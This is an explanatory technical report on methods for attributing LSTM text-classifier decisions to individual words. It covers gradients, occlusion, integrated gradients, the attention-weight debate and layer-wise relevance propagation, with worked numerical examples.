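# Attributing recurrent network decisions to words and comparing learned word meanings with standard embeddings

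## What does it mean to attribute a recurrent network's decision to words?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read so far in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Given a film review, the network reads the words in order, updates its hidden state at each one, and after the last word converts the state into a decision such as "positive" or "negative". The decision alone doesn't show which words led to it. Attributing the decision to words means giving each input word a number for how much it counted for or against that decision. A related line of research looks at the vocabulary rather than a single text, and compares how a trained network handles words with how general-purpose word representations arrange them.

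Recurrent networks were once a standard building block of language processing. Transformers, which process all positions of a text at once, have since replaced them in most language modelling, partly because they train more efficiently, according to *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026). But Mamba and other state space models still carry a state vector that serves the same function as a recurrent hidden layer, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) still rates the LSTM, the best-known recurrent design, as a strong baseline for specialised time-series problems with limited data. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) points out that a state that persists from step to step also gives researchers an explicit object to examine.

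### From words to a class

Networks compute with numbers, so each word first needs a vector, its word embedding. A table holds one such vector for every word in the vocabulary. The networks that Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested used embeddings with 300 entries. Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the $t$-th word and $h_t$ for the hidden state after it. The network applies the same function at every step:

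$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

*Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits a recurrent classifier into this transition function and a prediction function, which maps a hidden state to class probabilities. The prediction function works on any hidden state, including those in the middle of a text, so one can track how the probabilities change after each word.

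In the simplest version, $F$ multiplies the old state and the new embedding by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes the sum into a fixed range. These networks are hard to train on long texts because the training signal is multiplied by another factor at each step it passes back through, so over many steps it tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large. These vanishing and exploding gradients were a key motivation for the LSTM (long short-term memory) and its simpler relative, the GRU (gated recurrent unit) (*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2026).

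The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. A gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal and so decide how much of it passes. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, give the most common form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) \\
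o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The vector $g_t$ holds the new content available at this step. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell stays, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Small differences in a forget gate compound with each word. After twenty words, an entry that stays at 0.95 preserves about 36% of an old value, while one that stays at 0.5 preserves only about a millionth.

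After the last word, number $T$, a linear layer gives each class $c$ a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$s_c = w_c^\top h_T + b_c, \qquad P_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Many text classifiers are bidirectional, meaning they run a second LSTM over the text from back to front and join the two final states before this last layer.

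### What a word's score stands for

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual formal definition. An attribution for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$, is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output. The definition includes a baseline because holding something responsible for an outcome means comparing that outcome with what would have happened without it. For a picture, the baseline can be a black image. For a text, it can be a row of zero vectors in place of the embeddings, provided that the network's output on it is close to neutral. Some methods, including the one the paper proposes, also guarantee that the contributions add up to the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline. Others have no explicit baseline, though they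 may imply one.

An attribution also needs a target class, because a word like "dull" may count for "negative" and against "positive". For explaining single texts, Arras and colleagues recommend using the class that the network predicted, since they found those explanations more helpful than ones for the true label. One must also choose whether to explain the raw score $s_c$ or the probability $P_c$. A word that raises every class score by the same amount looks important when explaining $s_c$ but has no effect on $P_c$.

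Attribution is still easier to interpret for a classifier that reads a review and names a class, because it has one output and only the words of the review can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning in a model that writes text, because each generated token is an output and then becomes an input to the next step. In one of the paper's experiments, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%, but these figures do not show that the question hardly mattered.

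Scores can be signed or unsigned. A signed score shows whether a word supports the target class or counts against it. An unsigned score, such as the squared size of a gradient, measures only how sensitive the output is to the word. The difference matters most for the lowest-ranked words, which are filler words if the scores are unsigned and evidence against the decision if they are signed.

Most methods first produce a number for each entry of each embedding, which is no use to a reader, since single entries rarely mean anything. The standard remedy is to add them up:

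$$R_{x_t} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} R_{x_{t,d}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the embedding. If a word has three entries with scores of +0.9, −0.4 and +0.1, the word gets +0.6. Strong contributions of opposite sign can cancel in this sum, so a word score near zero does not prove that the network ignored the word.

All of this concerns one text at a time. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) follows common usage in calling an explanation of a single observation local and an explanation of the entire model global. A local attribution therefore scores a word in one particular review, while a global attribution gives the word a single score for the whole model.

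### One word, two contributions

Arras and colleagues examined a film-review classifier, a bidirectional LSTM from earlier work, that misclassified the positive review "it never fails to engage us". To see why, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the words. The resulting word scores suggested that the network had not taken "never" into account. Yet it did pick up the negation in the shorter text "never engages us", which it classified as negative. The researchers suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the effect of "never" in the full sentence.

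They found a more regular pattern when they built two-word phrases from a negation and a positive word. Across 213 phrases that the network classed as negative, the negation scored +2.5 on average towards "negative" and the positive word −1.4. So "good" after a negation still counts as evidence against a negative verdict, but the negation outweighs it. This is the desired behaviour, but the average covers only phrases where the negation worked. The network classed 60% of all the phrases they originally built as negative and 14% as positive. It handled negated negative words much worse, classing 1% as neutral and the rest as negative or very negative, as if the negation were not there.

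The LSTM equations show why no word can have a fixed contribution. If the cell starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives the final cell state as a sum with one term per word:

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j \Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

The term for word $t$ also depends on the other words, so it can't be read as that word's share alone. The factors $i_t$ and $g_t$ depend on $h_{t-1}$, and so on every earlier word, while the product of forget gates depends on the later words. Changing "fails" to another verb therefore also changes the terms for the words around it. Attribution methods differ in how they credit words for these joint effects.

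### Faithful and plausible explanations

A list of highlighted words can look right even if the model didn't base its decision on them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on reasons the model never used.

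An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In one collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group. A classifier trained on these posts probably learns to treat the name as a sign of the electronics group. Poerner and colleagues show a post in which an explanation method marked "Kolstad" as relevant and a human annotator did not. Grading the method by its agreement with the annotator would count this as an error, though the method very likely found a word the classifier relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement altogether, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

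They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies the model and loses something, and they prefer to measure faithfulness by degree. How to measure it is still an open validation problem, according to Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. A strange-looking score may therefore mean that the attribution method failed or that the network really used a strange cue, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

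### Words that count as neighbours

A different question is which words an embedding places close to each other. Standard embeddings, such as GloVe, word2vec and fastText, are trained on large amounts of general text without task labels. They rely on the distributional hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings (*From Frequency to Meaning*, 2010). Training gives such words similar vectors, so a small distance between two vectors roughly means that their words appear in similar contexts.

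Words that appear in similar contexts do not always have similar meanings. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) notes that the distributional hypothesis covers words that are merely related as well as words that are alike. Even opposites can appear in similar contexts. "Love" and "hate" both concern emotion and fit many of the same sentences, and *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) cites them as antonyms with highly similar embeddings. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) compared strongly contrasting pairs with synonyms and random pairs, and found that contrasting words do tend to share contexts. This may not matter in a general-purpose embedding, but a sentiment classifier that treated "love" and "hate" as near-equivalents would be of little use, so training for the task has to separate such words somewhere in the network.

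Comparing the word meanings the network learned with a standard embedding can show where this has happened, and researchers call the comparison "contrastive". The word has an older use in the study of explanations, where it refers to questions of the form "why this rather than that?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies this idea to language models by explaining the difference between two scores, $q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$, where $y_t$ is the token the model predicted and $y_f$ is the alternative. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the word "dog" helps explain why a model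 predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" helps explain why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking".

Wei and colleagues approximate a recurrent network by a weighted automaton, a model with finitely many states, and derive a vector for each word from it. They then compare these vectors with GloVe embeddings. They call this comparison of two representations of the same words "contrastive", and the rest of this report uses the term only in that sense. "Exercise" and "sports" are close in GloVe, but in a classifier of news titles, "exercise" pushed the decision towards health and "sports" pushed it towards sport.

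Two words can push a prediction equally towards "negative" after one opening of a review and unequally after another, so a word's score in one review does not show which other words could have replaced it. Madsen and colleagues accordingly list the importance of tokens for a prediction and the relations between words in a model as separate things to explain. For a recurrent classifier, the two questions are which words drove a decision and which words the network treats as interchangeable.

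## What do gradients, deleted words and attention weights show?

The most direct way to find which words drove a decision is to change the input and measure how the output changes. Researchers can change each word's embedding slightly, which gives a gradient, or delete whole words. Many recurrent classifiers also compute an attention weight for each word, and researchers often presented these weights as explanations without further work.

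### From gradients to word scores

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} s_c$ of a class score with respect to a word's embedding has one entry for each entry of the embedding. Each is the rate at which the score would rise if that embedding entry grew. The squared gradient turns them into a single number per word:

$$R_{x_t} = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} s_c(x) \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left( \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{t,d}} \right)^2$$

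This score is unsigned because whether a word supports the class also depends on the value of its embedding, which the formula leaves out. For example, a toy classifier might use a single number as each word's embedding and compute the score for "positive" as $2x_1 + 2x_2$. If "superb" has the value 1 and "dull" the value −1, "superb" adds 2 to the score and "dull" subtracts 2, yet the squared gradient is 4 for both.

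Multiplying the gradient by the embedding restores the sign:

$$R_{x_t} = (\nabla_{x_t} s_c(x))^\top x_t$$

In the toy case, gradient × input gives +2 and −2. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this method has an implicit baseline of zero, because the product is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and gradient × input with two investments that grow by factors of 1.05 and 10. These factors are the gradients, and an investor would use them to decide where to put the next dollar. If the investor had already put $100,000 into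 the first and $1,000 into the second, the products, $105,000 and $10,000, would show how much of the final $115,000 came from each. The products rank the investments in the opposite order to the gradients.

Arras and colleagues tested how much the missing sign matters. They took film-review sentences that an LSTM had misclassified and deleted up to three words from each, starting with those that scored lowest for the true class. If the scores are signed, these should be the words that pushed the network toward the wrong class, so deleting them should raise accuracy. On a scale where random deletion is 0 and the best method is 100, gradient × input scored 31. The squared gradient, whose lowest-ranked words are mostly filler, scored −18.

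Both methods need just one forward and one backward pass, but they use only the slope at the actual input. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline input $x'$ to the text $x$:

$$R_{x_{t,d}} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $s_c(x) - s_c(x')$. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. If the word scores don't add up to roughly the right total, more points are needed. The zero-vector baseline doesn't correspond to any text the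 network could receive. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

### Taking a word out

Occlusion sets one word's embedding to zero, runs the network again and records the change. One can measure the change in the class score or in the class probability:

$$R_{x_t} = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{|x_t = 0}), \qquad R_{x_t} = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{|x_t = 0})$$

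Both versions are signed, but they can give very different values. Suppose there are two classes, the non-target class always scores 0, and a word adds 3 points to the target class's score. If the word raises that score from 5 to 8, the target's probability rises by only 0.006. If it raises the score from −1 to 2, the probability rises by 0.61 and the decision changes to the target class. The score difference is 3 in both cases, so it is just as large when the network would have chosen the target class without the word.

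Occlusion needs no gradients, and it measures the actual change in the output rather than estimating it. But it takes one extra forward pass per word, and each pass processes the whole text, so the computation grows with the square of the length. A more serious problem is that a network trained on complete sentences was not trained on sentences with gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about images with altered pixels, where the score may drop simply because the training data contained no such inputs. Removing the word entirely instead of replacing it with a zero vector doesn't solve the problem, since the shortened sentence may be ungrammatical.

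### When either of two words is enough

Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network to show where both gradients and single deletions fail. It computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, \; x_1 + x_2)$$

and the input is $(1, 1)$. One can think of a review that contains both "dull" and "tedious", where either word alone would bring the score for "negative" to its maximum of 1.

At this input the sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change to either value leaves $f$ at 1. The partial derivatives, squared gradients and gradient × input are therefore all zero. Occlusion also gives the first word a score of zero, because $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and the same holds for the second. Neither word matters according to these scores, but removing both would lower $f$ to 0.

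For integrated gradients from a zero baseline, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the line, so $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each partial derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half, and 0 after that:

$$R_1 = R_2 = \int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0 \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two halves add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$. Reviewers often repeat themselves, so this kind of redundancy is not unusual. Deleting words in pairs would also reveal it, but a review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs to test.

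Occlusion instead assigns too much credit when both words are necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. Setting either value to 0 makes the output 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Integrated gradients gives the first value 1 and the second 0, because the smaller value alone determines the output all along the line. Shapley values, a credit-sharing rule from game theory, would give each value 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the integrated gradients and Shapley results "somewhat subjective".

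Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion scores match the effect of removing any one input and integrated gradients match the effect of removing all of them, but none of the methods they analysed matches the effect of removing every possible subset unless the model behaves linearly. In the "dull" and "tedious" case, both scores must be 0 to fit the single deletions, but they must add up to 1 to fit the double deletion. When the researchers deleted random subsets of inputs, occlusion scores predicted the effect of small deletions well but became steadily worse as the subsets grew. All the methods were equivalent for a shallow feed-forward classifier of film reviews, though, because it treated each word almost independently of its context.

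### Two early studies of sentiment networks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied gradient scores from image recognition to recurrent sentiment classifiers. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film-review sentences and phrases, and plotted the absolute value of the derivative for each entry of each word's embedding. For "I hate the movie", all three networks were most sensitive to "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM was sensitive to almost nothing else. "Hate" still stood out when the sentence continued with "that I saw last night", but the simple network spread more of its sensitivity over irrelevant words.

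Their third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple network classified it as very negative, but classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have determined the classification of the full sentence, although the derivatives were high only for the second clause and so suggested that the network had not retained the first. Li and colleagues present this as a limit of the method, which approximates a highly nonlinear function by its slope at one point.

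A year later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned to deletion. They compared the loss on the correct label, $S = -\log P$, with and without a word $w$, and averaged the relative change over all test texts $E$ that contain the word:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e, \neg w) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, but its tables match the order given here. The averaging makes this an early example of global attribution. Nearly all the top words were strong sentiment words. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM and 32 in the one-directional LSTM, while the simple network's highest score was 8.3, for "pathetic". The researchers conclude that LSTMs focus better on sentiment words, probably because of their gates.

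Part of the gap may be an artifact of the scoring, since dividing by $S(e)$ inflates the scores of confident networks. A word scores about 104 if deleting it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, but less than 4 if the probability falls to 0.35 from 0.80.

Negative scores were useful for finding errors because they mark words whose removal improves the prediction. The strongest case was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. Its score of −0.90 means erasing it removed 90% of the loss. Other examples were "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this". In each case, the surrounding words cancel or reverse the word's usual sentiment, and the network did not account for this.

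Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, which avoids the problem of redundant words. Checking every combination would take too long, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose which words to delete. The reward was $1/|D|$ for changing the class by deleting $|D|$ words, and zero if the class stayed the same. On hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, location and value, the deletions were mostly phrases about the relevant aspect. The method had to delete more words for a bidirectional LSTM than for a network with a separate memory, and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is easier to interpret. But the LSTM was also less accurate on all four aspects than a linear model that counts word pairs, so the stray deletions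 may reflect its poor classification.

### Attention weights as word scores

A classifier with attention doesn't rely on the last hidden state alone. It gives every hidden state a weight and passes their weighted average to the output layer. In the additive form common in recurrent classifiers,

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_t + W_q q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

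where $q$ is a query, such as the question in a question-answering task. The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to one. They need no extra computation, and it is tempting to colour each word by its weight and call the result an explanation. But the weights have no sign, and there is only one set of them for all the classes. They also belong to hidden states and not to words. In a bidirectional LSTM, $h_t$ can carry information from any word in the text, and a word can affect the output through the recurrent connections even if its own position gets almost no weight.

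Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of bidirectional LSTMs in text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions.

In the first test, the researchers ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one based on leaving out each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the classification datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each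 word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. The researchers suspect that agreement was low with the LSTM because its recurrent hidden states mix information from many words before attention weighs them. They concede that irrelevant words add noise to τ. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better on most datasets, and noise should have lowered their agreement too.

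The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often had little effect on the output. The researchers then searched, text by text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum their measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, a few words indicate the diagnosis, and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

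### The reply and the trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for substitute weights. The network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace chose the substitutes without using those parameters. They also searched separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce one number, and its success is unsurprising. Finding a second possible explanation also does not make the first one false.

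In their own experiments, they first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When they forced all weights to be equal, performance on two news datasets barely changed; on one, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets, because weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the classifier from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short film-review sentences, but for patients without diabetes the weights differed so much between runs that the substitute weights Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

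They then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights far away, with the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here TVD measures the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. This adversary has to produce all its attention weights from one set of parameters, which is much harder than adjusting them text by text. Even so, one such network had very different attention weights from the original and scored 0.905 on long film reviews from IMDb, against the original's 0.902.

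Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether those weights were as good as the originals by giving them to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context and can't change the weights. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores; SST is the set of short film-review sentences.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
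| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the ordinary LSTM were better than those the simple classifier learned for itself. The adversary's weights were far worse on three of the four datasets. Normal training therefore leads attention towards useful words. But the IMDb results also support the critics. The adversarial LSTM classified reviews as well as the original, even though its weights were a poor guide to the useful words. A recurrent network can evidently reach the right answer without weights that identify the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should concern anyone looking for one faithful explanation, and they defend attention mainly as a source of plausible ones.

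### What later work settled

Later studies narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention often fails to identify the hidden states that matter most to the output. But they acknowledged that the words with the highest weights generally influence the output more than those with the lowest, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

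A better explanation of why recurrent networks are a hard case comes from 2020 work cited in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), which traced the failure in LSTMs to hidden states that resemble one another. If every $h_t$ is nearly the same vector, their weighted average is nearly the same for any choice of weights, so shuffling the weights can't change much. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tried to fix this by adding training objectives, such as predicting masked words, to bidirectional LSTM classifiers. On newsgroup posts, making the weights equal lowered performance by 9.8 points for an ordinary classifier and by 76.3 for one trained with the masked-word objective. On a set of news articles, however, equal weights lowered performance slightly less with the objective than without it.

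Whether adversarial training produces different attention weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the training and again found different weights for classification, but not for question answering or inference. Most of the evidence against attention thus comes from classification, where a whole text gets a single label.

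Even the correlation test, which both sides had accepted, became somewhat less convincing. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, cite Neely and colleagues' (2021) argument that agreement between explanation methods doesn't measure quality unless the right answer is known. Gradients and leave-one-out both miss redundant words, so a low correlation with them doesn't by itself show that attention is a poor explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon, partly for this reason.

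There is more agreement on what to use in practice. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to score input words when gradient and occlusion methods exist for that purpose. Lopardo and colleagues reach a similar view by deriving explicit formulas for several kinds of explanation in a one-layer attention classifier without recurrence. In their sentiment prediction example, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only attention ranked "popular" above it.

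## How can a prediction be divided among the words?

Gradient and deletion methods measure how the output changes when the words change. Other methods divide the class score among the words, so that the shares add up to the score or close to it. This is easy in a linear layer, because the output is a sum and each term belongs to one input. But a gate multiplies two values, and a product such as 0.8 × (−0.5) has no separate terms to assign to them. The methods differ mainly in how they divide such products.

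### Passing relevance back through an LSTM

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for feed-forward networks. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to LSTMs. After the network classifies the text, LRP gives the output neuron of the target class a relevance equal to its score $s_c$ and gives the other output neurons zero. It then passes the relevance backward layer by layer to the word embeddings. Each word's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's entries.

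In a linear layer, neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The ε-rule gives each input a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to its part of that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$, 0.001 in the 2017 experiments, keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1, the bias contributes +0.5, and the neuron has a relevance of 5. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the inputs get 3/2.5 and −1/2.5 of that relevance, or +6 and −2. These add up to 4, and the remaining 1 is the bias's share, which is not assigned to any input.

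A variant of the rule spreads the bias's share evenly over the inputs, which gives +6.5 and −1.5 and restores the total of 5. But the bias is the same for every text, so this credits words with an effect they did not cause. Arras and colleagues let the biases absorb relevance by default. LRP scores for an LSTM therefore usually do not add up to the class score, even when the implementation is correct.

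Two more rules complete the method. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as tanh. Where a gate multiplies a signal, all the relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it controlled how much of the signal reached the next layer and therefore how much relevance can come back.

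In an LSTM, the ε-rule first carries relevance from $s_c$ to the entries of $h_T$. Each entry is a product of $\tanh(c_T)$ and the output gate, so all of its relevance goes to the cell state $c_T$. The cell state is the sum of old content, $f_T \odot c_{T-1}$, and new content, $i_T \odot g_T$, which share its relevance in proportion to their values. If an entry holds 0.6 of old content and 0.2 of new, three quarters of its relevance goes to $c_{T-1}$ and one quarter to $g_T$. The ε-rule then divides the relevance of $g_T$ between the last word's embedding, the previous hidden state $h_{T-1}$ and the bias. The relevance that reaches $h_{T-1}$ moves on to $c_{T-1}$, and the same steps repeat for the previous word.

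The forget gate still affects the scores in this scheme, because when it is nearly closed, little old content remains in the sum and little relevance flows to earlier words. But a word receives no relevance for opening or closing a gate, so if the only effect of "not" were to close the input gate on the next word, "not" would score zero.

In practice, negations did receive scores in the film-review classifier that Arras and colleagues tested, and the scores depended on the words that followed. With "very negative" as the target class, "n't" and "not" counted against the class before "waste" or "horrible" and in favour of it before "funny" or "good". The network must therefore have passed at least part of the negation through the signals.

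### What should a gate receive?

Other researchers have proposed different rules for the product $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$ of a gate and a signal. Arras and colleagues compared four of them in 2019. One splits the relevance equally. The proportional rule treats the product as if it were a sum:

$$R_g = \frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s} R_j, \qquad R_s = \frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s} R_j$$

The absolute rule replaces each value in these fractions with its absolute value. Take a gate of 0.8, a signal of −0.5 and a relevance of −0.4 at their product:

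| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | −0.4 |
| Equal split | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Proportional | −1.07 | +0.67 |
| Absolute | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Every row adds up to −0.4, so conservation of relevance is no basis for choosing between the rules. The proportional rule is the hardest to defend. It turns evidence against the class into evidence for it, simply because the signal is negative and the gate is larger. It is also unstable. If the signal were −0.79 and the relevance still −0.4, the gate would get −32 and the signal +31.6. The rule divides by $z_g + z_s$, a sum that the network never computes.

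Equal split gives half the relevance to a gate even when the gate stays at 1 for every text and so changes nothing. That relevance then passes to the words and biases that feed the gate. But unlike signal-take-all, equal split can credit a word that acts through a gate. In an arithmetic task with known answers, signal-take-all recovered the numbers that an LSTM had added.

That rule has since spread beyond text. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and applies it to GRU gates in networks for graphs that change over time. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) instead uses LSTM rules with adjustable coefficients that set how much relevance each input receives. Someone has to choose these coefficients, and different choices give different explanations of the same prediction.

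### When LRP is the same as gradient × input

In some networks, LRP is just another way to compute gradient × input. Suppose the relevance of each neuron in a layer equals its value times its gradient, $R_j = z_j \, \partial s_c / \partial z_j$. This holds at the output, where the gradient is 1. With $\epsilon = 0$, the ε-rule gives the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, z_j \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z_j} = z_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z_j} = z_i \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z_i}$$

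so the property carries over from layer to layer. It also survives an activation function $\varphi$ if $\varphi(z) = \varphi'(z) \, z$. The rectifier used in many feed-forward networks, which outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, meets this condition.

The equality fails in two places in an LSTM, the first being tanh. At $z = 2$, tanh outputs 0.96, and LRP passes all of that output's relevance. The slope there is only 0.07, so gradient × input passes 0.07 × 2, or 0.14. The same flattening made the gradients for "dull" and "tedious" small.

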